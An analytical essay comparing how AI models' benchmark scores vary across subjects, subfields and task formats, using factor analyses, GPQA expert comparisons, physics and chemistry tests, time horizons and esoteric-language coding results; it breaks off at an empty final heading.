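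This agreement makes it reasonable to summarise a model with one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale, using much the same formula as item response theory. They acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and the prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These gaps look like mild specialisms, though the index treats them as error.

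Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in such gaps. The first component of the index's data explained about half the variance, and all the benchmarks with large weights in it had positive weights. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and the analysis filled in the missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

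A more complete table gives a stronger first component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 configurations of leading models, each a model at one reasoning setting with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the second was smaller than random data would produce. Zhu had expected the four benchmarks that imitated paid professional work or multi-step tool use to form a separate factor, but they did not.

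Even so, a single number did not capture all the variation in scores. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, and it reversed when the predictions used methods based on decision trees. The gain also appeared for most of the other eight benchmarks, which suggests that the whole set has weak extra dimensions.

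Subject labels may be a poor guide to where those dimensions are. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measured how many dimensions a benchmark effectively has by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of its components' shares of the variance. The result is 1 when one component holds all the variance, and 5 when five components share it equally. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers 14 subjects from biology to economics, but its subject scores had an effective dimension of just 1.1. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but contained about eight or nine statistically significant dimensions.

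Models therefore seem to differ more in the kinds of task they can do than in the subjects they know. Subject averages also hide scattered failures. When Sha and Zhao analysed MMLU-Pro question by question, its effective dimension rose from 1.1 to 6.8, although they warn that right-or-wrong data exaggerates the number. A model could have many gaps in its knowledge of chemistry and still get the average chemistry score that its general level predicts.

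### One ability, or many that improve together

A general factor could come from one ability or several, and Epoch AI contrasts these two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

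If the deep world is the real one, a model's general level should carry over to a neglected field. In the contingent world, good scores elsewhere are only weak evidence that the model will do well there, because nobody has worked on improving models in that field. Epoch AI treats the second component it found as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength in agentic coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

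It suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks from cognitive psychology, comes close to such a test. Across 54 models, the first component accounted for 39% of the variance, well below its share on standard benchmarks, and it rose with model size. Two working-memory measures that correlate at 0.32 in people correlated at only 0.08 in models, even though the models' scores were highly reliable. These results tend to support the contingent explanation, but the tasks differ from ordinary benchmarks in so many ways that the lower share could have other causes.

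### Why mixing old and new models raises correlations

The choice of models also affects the correlations. GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a recent model on practically everything, so if a table includes both, any two benchmarks will correlate strongly. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures, and that benchmarks covering only recent models may produce less similar rankings.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, whose variance across models is 9, and a part specific to that benchmark, whose variance is 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first component of five such benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variance. If we include only models from the same few months, and this halves the standard deviation of general ability, its variance falls to 2.25. The correlation then drops to 0.69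 and the first component's share to 75%, even though the models are exactly as specialised as before.

Real data shows the same sensitivity. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models do better on both tests and this hides the negative relationship within the selected group.

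Researchers correct for this in two main ways. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, which lowered the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The sizes of many leading models are secret, so Zhu used release date instead, which accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. Both adjustments probably remove too much, because newer and larger models really are more capable. But the differences that remain matter to someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

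The reported shares also depend on technical choices. Kearns first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. After a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. In Zhu's data, the same kind of transformation raised the first factor's share to about 92%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that nearly all the correlations are positive.

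Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Removing the trend over time from all 19 models with complete scores reduced the share from 90% to 77%. However, each period contained only seven models, and none of the tests confirmed a second component. Halving the spread of general ability in the simple model also produced almost exactly the same fall between periods. Growing specialisation could explain the fall, but so could models becoming more alike in overall strength.

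Krakauer's other evidence is that removing the first component makes seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper interprets this as a set of trade-offs, for example between broad knowledge and coding. Much of the pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing that component. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the scores left for each model must add up to roughly zero. A model above its own average on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others. Five equally correlated benchmarks with no trade-offs would have an average correlation of −0.25 after the same step.

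Among individual pairs of fields, scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science (+0.59), and scores in grade-school arithmetic correlated with scores in coding (+0.53). With 19 models, these correlations are suggestive at most.

### Subjects that depart from the general ranking

Much larger samples exist for open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' scores was 0.916. The researchers then estimated each model's ability in every subject and calculated the overall ability scale that best matched all 56 on average. In most subjects, the models ranked almost exactly as they did on this scale, but in a few they did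 not.

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general scale |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.00 |
| Professional law | 0.99 |
| College chemistry | 0.96 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.94 |
| College physics | 0.93 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.90 |
| High school mathematics | 0.89 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.85 |
| Global facts | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.44 |

The models' general level thus predicts their ranking in law very well but their ranking in college mathematics poorly. Several of the other subjects where it predicts poorly are also quantitative. Xie and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the subjects and found that they differed mainly in how mathematical they were. This is the closest thing in the data to a human-style specialism. It does not follow the boundaries of academic fields very neatly, though, since the models' ranking in elementary mathematics is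 far closer to their general ranking than their ranking in college mathematics is.

Some of these departures may be noise. Most models found the mathematical questions hard, and when many models guess among four options, luck partly determines their ranking. Luck is a less likely explanation for moral scenarios, which has 895 questions, more than any other subject except professional law. The sample is also narrow, since about 98% of the models are community-made variants of a few open models, and half of those with a known size have around 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Leading models may not show the same departures.

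Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar compromise between one ability and many in *AI Cartography*, after comparing six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models. The structure that best combined a good fit with accurate predictions had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given two unseen answers, one right and one wrong, it identified the right one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a structure with only a general factor.

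A single model can still rank much lower in one field than it does overall. On the leaderboard of 4,576 models that Sha and Zhao studied, the overall leader across six equally weighted benchmarks ranked 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but a user who picked this model for mathematics would have passed over 440 models that scored higher.

### Perfect correlation with a 40-point drop

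Suppose three models take tests in two fields.

| Model | Field A | Field B | Drop | A, minus the column average | B, minus the column average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 50 | 40 points | +10 | +10 |
| Second | 80 | 40 | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 70 | 30 | 40 points | −10 | −10 |

The scores in the two fields correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance, yet every model loses 40 points from one field to the other. The analysis can't detect this loss because it first subtracts each column's average, which removes any difference between the fields that all the models share. Sha and Zhao subtract each question's average to keep easy and hard questions from distorting their results. That makes sense for comparing models, but it discards the information needed to tell whether any one model scores equally well across fields.

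Scores in two fields can correlate perfectly even when models drop by large and unequal amounts from one field to the other. Three models that score 90/60, 80/40 and 70/20 have a perfect correlation, though the best model loses 30 points and the worst loses 50. Three models that score 81/79, 80/81 and 79/80 have a correlation of −0.5, but none of their scores changes by more than 2 points. Neither a high nor a low correlation therefore shows whether scores fall steeply between fields.

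The study of Humanity's Last Exam has the same limitation. Sharma and colleagues gave their simulated questions the same difficulties as the real ones. If every model scored lower in engineering than in the humanities, the simulated models would too, and the comparison would not reveal the gap. Their result is evidence against models having separate strengths in different subjects, but it leaves open whether all of them are weaker in some subjects than in others. As in the earlier worked example, only scores from each field's own experts could show whether the models share a weakness or the questions are harder.

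The correlations show that models, unlike human specialists, mostly keep the same ranking from one subject to another. A chemist does better than a lawyer in chemistry but worse in law. A person who doubts a chemist's opinion on a contract can ask a lawyer, but a second model may be weak in the same places as the first, because models largely share whatever falloff they have.

Adding human scores to the data can expose a weakness that all the models share. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added nine levels of human test-taker, from an average person to a committee of experts. A single scale then no longer fit the scores, and the analysis needed four dimensions, including abstract puzzles and scientific knowledge. Most people solve the abstract visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions,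 while many models do the opposite. At the end of August 2026, the leading models were above every human level in scientific knowledge but still below the experts on the puzzles.

The details of the four dimensions are uncertain, because only 6% of the table's cells contained a score and different runs of the calculation produced the same dimensions only with extra assumptions. But the raw scores are enough to show that more than one scale is needed, since people scored higher than models on the puzzles and lower in science.

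## How one model's accuracy changes from one subfield to the next

To find a weakness that all models share, we need the models' raw scores in several fields and the scores of each field's own experts on the same questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes closest to providing both. When David Rein and colleagues created it in 2023, they gave the questions to experts in the relevant field and to experts in other fields, who could search the web. Many models have since answered the same questions.

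### Experts, outsiders and models on GPQA

Experts scored 65% in their own field and outsiders scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. If people guess among the four options whenever they don't know, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. In item response theory, with discrimination set at 1, that is a drop of roughly 2.1 units of ability, compared with the 1.14 units the chess specialists lost outside the openings they specialize in.

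GPQA's questions probably exaggerate how much accuracy human experts lose outside their own fields. The full title calls them "Google-proof" because they were designed to be hard for outsiders to answer even with a search engine. On ordinary graduate exam questions, the outsiders would probably have scored closer to the experts.

Most published model scores are for Diamond, the subset that contains only questions most outsiders failed. The human scores compiled around the start of September 2026 for the four-dimensional scale in the previous section include Diamond scores of 81% for domain experts and 22% for "skilled generalists", who are the outsiders here.

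| Test-taker | All GPQA questions | Diamond subset |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own field | 65% | 81% |
| Experts from other fields, with web access | 34% | 22% |
| Gap between them | 31 points | 59 points |
| Best model in the September 2026 compilation | not given | 95% |

Choosing the questions this way nearly doubles the human gap, although nobody's knowledge has changed. The outsiders even fall below the guessing rate, because the selection discards their lucky guesses along with the questions they could answer. Suppose three people guess blindly on every question, and we keep only the questions that at most one of them got right. Their average on those questions is about 17%, not 25%. The same selection raises the experts' score. (Since that score is 81% and not 100%, the rule that both experts must be right evidently had exceptions.)

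Artificial Analysis reports a newer top score on Diamond of 96.3%, or about seven errors, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even if all seven fell within one third of the questions, the model would still score 89% on that third, so its accuracy cannot drop as far as the outsiders' did across a large part of the test. There could be a smaller drop, but seven errors are too few to locate it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains that the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have reached the ceiling.

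The same compilation of human scores allows a better check on two fields, chemistry and biology. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, has a separate section for each.

| Test-taker | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 60.5% | 43.3% | 17.2 points |
| Best model | 87.5% | 80.9% | 6.6 points |

The models' scores in the second row are lower in chemistry than in biology, but the experts' scores drop further, which suggests that the chemistry questions are harder. If the two groups of experts were equally good at their own subjects, these results show no falloff in the models' ability from biology to chemistry, and the models may even be slightly stronger in chemistry.

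Chemists with doctorates get fewer than half of the chemistry questions right, presumably because the test covers far more of chemistry than any one chemist works on. Part of a model's apparent advantage over specialists therefore comes from its breadth within the field, and the model may not beat a specialist on the specialist's own topic.

### Scores in neighbouring subfields

Moving from one branch of mathematics to another is a much smaller change for a mathematician than moving between whole disciplines such as biology and chemistry. Benchmarks with finer divisions rarely include specialists from every subfield, so we can only partly tell from them whether a low score is due to a weak model or hard questions.

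*ChemPro* (2026) sorts chemistry questions by difficulty before comparing branches of the subject. At the easy level, models with about 7 billion parameters averaged 98% in biochemistry and 86% in inorganic chemistry. At the medium level, they averaged 91% and 80%. A group of three models in the class of GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 100% and 91% at the easy level. The gap between the two branches is therefore around ten points at the same nominal difficulty, but this comparison assumes that questions with the same difficulty label are equally hard in both branches. These models are also old, and a score of 100% doesn't show whether they could answer harder questions.

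Another way is to check whether different models score low in the same subfields. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend results from theoretical physics papers. The percentages below combine the scored items from 29 of its tasks, except that those for GLM-5.2 leave out five tasks on which it has no result.

| Model | Quantum physics | Astrophysics | High-energy physics | Statistical physics | Condensed matter |
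|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 97% | 83% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 84% | 76% | 91% | 83% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82% | 52% | 70% | 67% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 48% | 62% | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 90% | 32% | 60% | 74% | 56% |

Qwen3.7-Max nearly matches the best models in quantum physics, but its score drops 57 points in astrophysics. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30 of the 31 astrophysics items right, so the tasks were not impossibly hard. Qwen3.7-Max is also 23 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in quantum physics but 16 points behind it in astrophysics. If one general ability determined all the scores, the two models should keep the same order. Even if the astrophysics tasks separated strong models from weak ones more sharply, that can't fully explain the drop.

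This is the clearest sign in these benchmarks that a model can lose competence steeply between neighbouring subfields, but it rests on seven tasks in each subfield. Within astrophysics, Qwen3.7-Max got every item right on one task and none on two others. That looks more like scattered gaps than a general weakness, and the model could have scored quite respectably if two of the papers had been different.

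*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller drops in a larger test, which gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gel images and micrographs. The models averaged 35.6% in chemistry, 34.7% in biology and 31.8% in materials science. Their average varied more within chemistry, from 41.6% in organic chemistry to 30.5% in inorganic chemistry, than across the three disciplines.

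GPT-6 Astra scored 61.7% in organic chemistry and 41.4% in polymer chemistry and physics. Judging by these percentages, the first subfield had about 230 questions and the second had 174, so a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average model also lost about 10 points between the two, so roughly half of GPT-6 Astra's drop is common to models in general. That shared drop could come from harder questions or from a shared weakness. Polymer chemists' scores could show which, but none took the test. Ignoring guessing, GPT-6 Astra's whole drop amounts to about 0.8 units of ability, less than the chess players lost outside their openings.

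Many of these questions belong to more than one subfield, with 2,895 subfield labels for 1,116 questions. A single question can therefore count towards two neighbouring scores and make them look more alike than they are. Refusals have the opposite effect, because Han and colleagues counted refusals and blocked responses as wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had 500 of them. Its overall score was 30.6%, but it got 55.5% of the other 616 questions right, about as high as the leading models' scores on the full test. Those 616 questions may have been easier, but it would still be a serious mistake to read the low overall score as ignorance of science.

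### When a harder subfield depends on the model

Hydro-science, the engineering of rivers, dams and water supply, mixes physics with rules and local facts, which makes it a useful field for finding weak spots. For *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese across nine subfields. Ten large commercial models averaged 83% on power systems, the best subfield, and 70% on each of the two worst, industry standards and background knowledge (for example, naming the largest freshwater lake in China).

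There were no human scores, so the 13-point range could reflect differences in difficulty alone. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets of the questions gave stable scores, which they describe as good "difficulty consistency", but this doesn't show that the subfields are equally hard. Random subsets would also give stable scores if one subfield were hard and another easy.

The comparison with six small open models is more useful.

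| Subfield | Small models | Large models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulics and river dynamics | 56% | 79% | 23 points |
| Industry standards | 61% | 70% | 9 points |

The small models did worse on hydraulics than on industry standards, while the large models did the reverse. Question difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, so each must depend at least partly on the models themselves. A user who switches from a small model to a large one would therefore be wrong to assume that hydraulics is still the weaker subfield.

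Accuracy also seems to vary less from one subfield to the next as models improve. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares multiple-choice accuracy in biology, AI, medicine, neuroscience, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Weakest area | Strongest area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chemistry, 43.2% | Neuroscience, 62.9% | 19.7 points |
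| DeepSeek R1 | Chemistry, 44.1% | Physics, 66.9% | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chemistry, 62.0% | AI, 76.5% | 14.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Medicine, 76.9% | Physics, 84.0% | 7.1 points |

Chemistry was the weakest area for the three older models, but GPT-5.4 scored 82.2% in it. High scores leave less room for differences, which could make any strong model look even across subfields. Converting the percentages to units of ability, again ignoring guessing, reduces this problem, and the spread still falls from about 0.9 units for DeepSeek R1 to about 0.5 for GPT-5.4. Four models are not many to base a trend on, but the result suggests that a subject where an older model was weak may not be a weak one for its successors.

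### When the subject label hides the skill

Some reported drops are much larger, but the studies behind them control for less. *ScienceArena* (2026) tests models on recent science olympiads, which are competitions for school students. Within chemistry, a subject that one teacher would cover, scores fell by 52 points, from 86.6% on analytical chemistry and spectroscopy to 34.7% on stereochemistry, which concerns the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Scores were 78.4% on physical chemistry and 71.8% on questions about organic structures.

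An AI model assigned the subject labels, some categories were small, and there is no check on whether stereochemistry questions are also harder for students. *ScienceArena* attributes the pattern mainly to mistakes about molecular structures, either in which atoms are connected or in how a group is oriented in space. If that is right, models would make the same mistakes in any branch of chemistry when a question depends on such a structure.

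The two chemistry tests also gave different results for organic chemistry. It had the highest score of the 17 subfields in the laboratory-evidence test, but scores on the olympiad questions about organic structures were among the lower ones. Both results can be right because "organic chemistry" includes interpreting spectra as well as drawing reaction products. A single accuracy figure for the subject depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

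Models are also uneven on open-ended work. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, prompted 30 model variants for as many distinct and coherent ideas as they could produce on 155 scientific questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. The better models also varied more from one question to the next, producing very long lists on some and short ones on others. Some of that variation is expected because the count has no upper limit, so a model that averages 30 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages three. These are also older models, and a long list of ideas may not include any good ones.

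### The same subject with a different kind of task

The kind of task can affect a model's accuracy more than the subject does, which suggests that subject isn't the main cause of the drops. *FrontierScience* (2026) has two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, one in the style of olympiads and the other in the style of research problems. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. Within each set, models did about equally well in the three sciences, with chemistry slightly ahead in both.

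The research problems may be harder for everyone, and the scoring is different because an AI judge grades each research answer against a list of criteria worth ten points. The 52-point drop therefore doesn't measure how sharply the model's competence falls off, but it does show that a user who knew only a question's subject would have very little idea whether GPT-5.2 could answer it.

The forecasting study found a similar contrast, with GPT-5.4's accuracy differing by more than 30 percentage points between question formats but by less than two between physics and chemistry. On multiple-choice questions it scored 84.0% in physics and 82.2% in chemistry. On questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would score 50%, it scored 51.0% and 50.2%.

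When the form of the task stays the same, a strong model can do almost equally well in very different subfields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from 11 areas of theoretical physics, ranging from fluid flow and microbes to black holes, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. With web search and code execution, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it solved 46. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

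Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. A specialist on one problem would often not know the terminology of the next. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in adjacent specialties considerably longer. That difference would show how sharply human competence drops outside a specialty, but nobody timed the adjacent experts to check it.

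GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, in classical physics, one of the most familiar of the 11 areas. The problem required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording called for bending the rules somewhat. None of the five systems in the study solved it. The failure seems due more to the problem's form than to its subject. No area had more than seven problems, though, so the test could miss a weakness. A model that fails a fifth of all problems in an area would still have about a one-in-three chance of solving five out of five.

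Weaker systems also made mistakes that subject labels would not predict. One problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper had solved a similar problem in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right literature and worked in the right subfield, but they used the paper's formulas without adapting them to four dimensions and got the answer wrong.

### From calculations to commissioned work

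The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge their work to be at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate recorded at the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is far below GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the physics problems, but the two results come from different models and measure quite different things.

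The length of the work doesn't explain this gap. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Many of the projects are therefore about as long as the physics problems. The outlet also reports that, on this index, the time a person needs is a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

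But the projects differ from the calculations in nearly every other respect. They cover different subjects and involve many kinds of file, visual judgement and a client's brief. The scoring is also harsher. If a project has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 83% of the time, the model will meet all ten in only about 16% of projects. A model can therefore be fairly competent at each part and still score low on whole projects, and we can't read the difference between 98% and 15.8% as a loss of competence between two fields.

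The figures also go out of date quickly. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, so the top rate rose about sixfold in less than a year.

General ability still doesn't guarantee competent office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

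### Time horizons in different domains

A fairer comparison between domains would put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses the time a task takes a human professional. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is close to the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

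P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula leaves out METR's correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, competition mathematics and graduate science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a 50-fold difference is about 3.4 units of ability, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute software task would have about a 3% chance on a computer-use task of the same length. This drop is bigger than the human one on GPQA, but the two estimates rest on such different assumptions that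 I would trust only the rough order of magnitude.

In one computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures examined. A person who can write software can nearly always use a web browser too, so this drop in accuracy doesn't match any boundary between fields of human expertise.

METR's comparison of domains used models that are now old, and many of its human completion times were estimates. Its newer measurements, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so we can't tell from them whether computer use has caught up with coding. The update of 8 May 2026 added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long.

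There is good evidence that a model's competence can have gaps even among similar tasks. On tasks from a few related technical fields that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its success therefore depended on which task it was given. If the agent had simply been operating at the edge of its ability, we would expect mixed results on most of the tasks.

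### Task form matters more than subject

The accuracy of strong recent models drops more when the kind of task changes than when the subject does. GPT-5.4's accuracy varied by 7 points across six research areas, and GPT-6 Astra's differed by 20 points between organic and polymer chemistry. When the kind of task changed within the same sciences, accuracy dropped by 30 to 50 points. Differences in question difficulty could account for some of each figure, but nobody has measured how much.

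Subject still matters for some models. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain Qwen3.7-Max's low score in astrophysics or the large models' smaller gains in industry standards. But the weak subfield differs from model to model, and neither task form nor subject predicts which of two similar tasks a model will fail. The models' failures look scattered, with large clusters around certain kinds of task, rather than increasing with distance from a strongest field as human experts' failures do.

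The comparison with people is incomplete because GPQA distinguishes only between people inside a field and people outside it, and its questions favour the insiders. A proper test would give models and specialists from near and remote subfields the same unfiltered questions, and would measure the distance between subfields numerically, as the pivot study does. It could start with the theoretical physics problems, with physicists from each of the 11 areas attempting the problems from the other ten under the same time limit and with the same web access.

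## Why models are weaker in some subfields than in others

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and each stage covers some subjects better than others. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A model could be weak in a subfield because little of the text covers it or few of the tasks require it. A model can also fail to learn an intermediate skill even when its training includes everything it needs.

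### How often a fact appears in the training text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models answer trivia questions better when more of their training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model in the BLOOM family answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

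Models seem to do worse on rare facts partly because fewer training documents cover them. Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, once on the full text and once after deleting every document they had matched to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many matched documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. The document counts are rough, because in a check of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues point out that human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, but those annotators had the relevant text in front of them, so this shows little about how hard the facts are to know.

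*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the comparison with nanochat, a small model whose training text is public. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Frequency mattered less when the model was given evidence along with the question, which suggests that a model with a good search tool should have fewer weak spots of this kind.

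Researchers disagree about how much frequency explains. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on new documents and found that frequency was the strongest predictor of whether they picked up a fact. The models learned facts about common subjects at first but later lost them, and barely learned facts about rare subjects. *LMEnt* (2025) concludes that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject also matter. Both can be right, since the strongest single predictor may still leave a lot unexplained.

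How often facts appear in training text could also help explain why different models tend to be weak in the same places. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of text and found that the same facts were rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Two companies that gather their training text separately will therefore probably still have similar gaps.

All of this evidence is about single facts. A subfield also has methods, and a method that is rare in one subfield may be common in another under a different name, so we can't infer a model's weakness in polymer chemistry, for example, directly from the number of papers on polymers.

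### The same problem in a rare programming language

Programming allows a better test of familiarity, because the same problem can be set in a common language and in a rare one. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and gave them to five leading models. The best models solved all 80 in Python. The models also had to solve the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and programs in Shakespeare read like plays.

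The table shows the best score any model reached with any of five prompting methods. Three of the methods gave the model up to five tries, with error messages after each. The last column comes from a follow-up study that let models work as agents, with file editing and unlimited test runs.

| Language | Repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Best score without full tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
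|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The drop from Python is at least 89 points, although the prompts included each language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Besides being unfamiliar, these languages are awkward by design, and a good human programmer would struggle with them too. Scores also don't follow the repository counts very well. Befunge-98, which lays out its instructions on a two-dimensional grid, has fewer repositories than Whitespace and about a twenty-fourth as many as Brainfuck, yet models did best in it.

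The follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), shows how much of the drop a strong agent can recover. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they often avoided writing the language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program to generate the code, then tested and corrected that program. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. The agents were still weak at writing Brainfuck and had been compensating with a skill from their strongest area.

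Weaker agents could not do the same. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages, although all six agents in the study scored between 73% and 80% on the ordinary Python repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Agents with similar scores on familiar work can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle something new. Describing the trick to the weaker agents hardly helped. When given working Python helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved only 7.

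### The same program with different symbols

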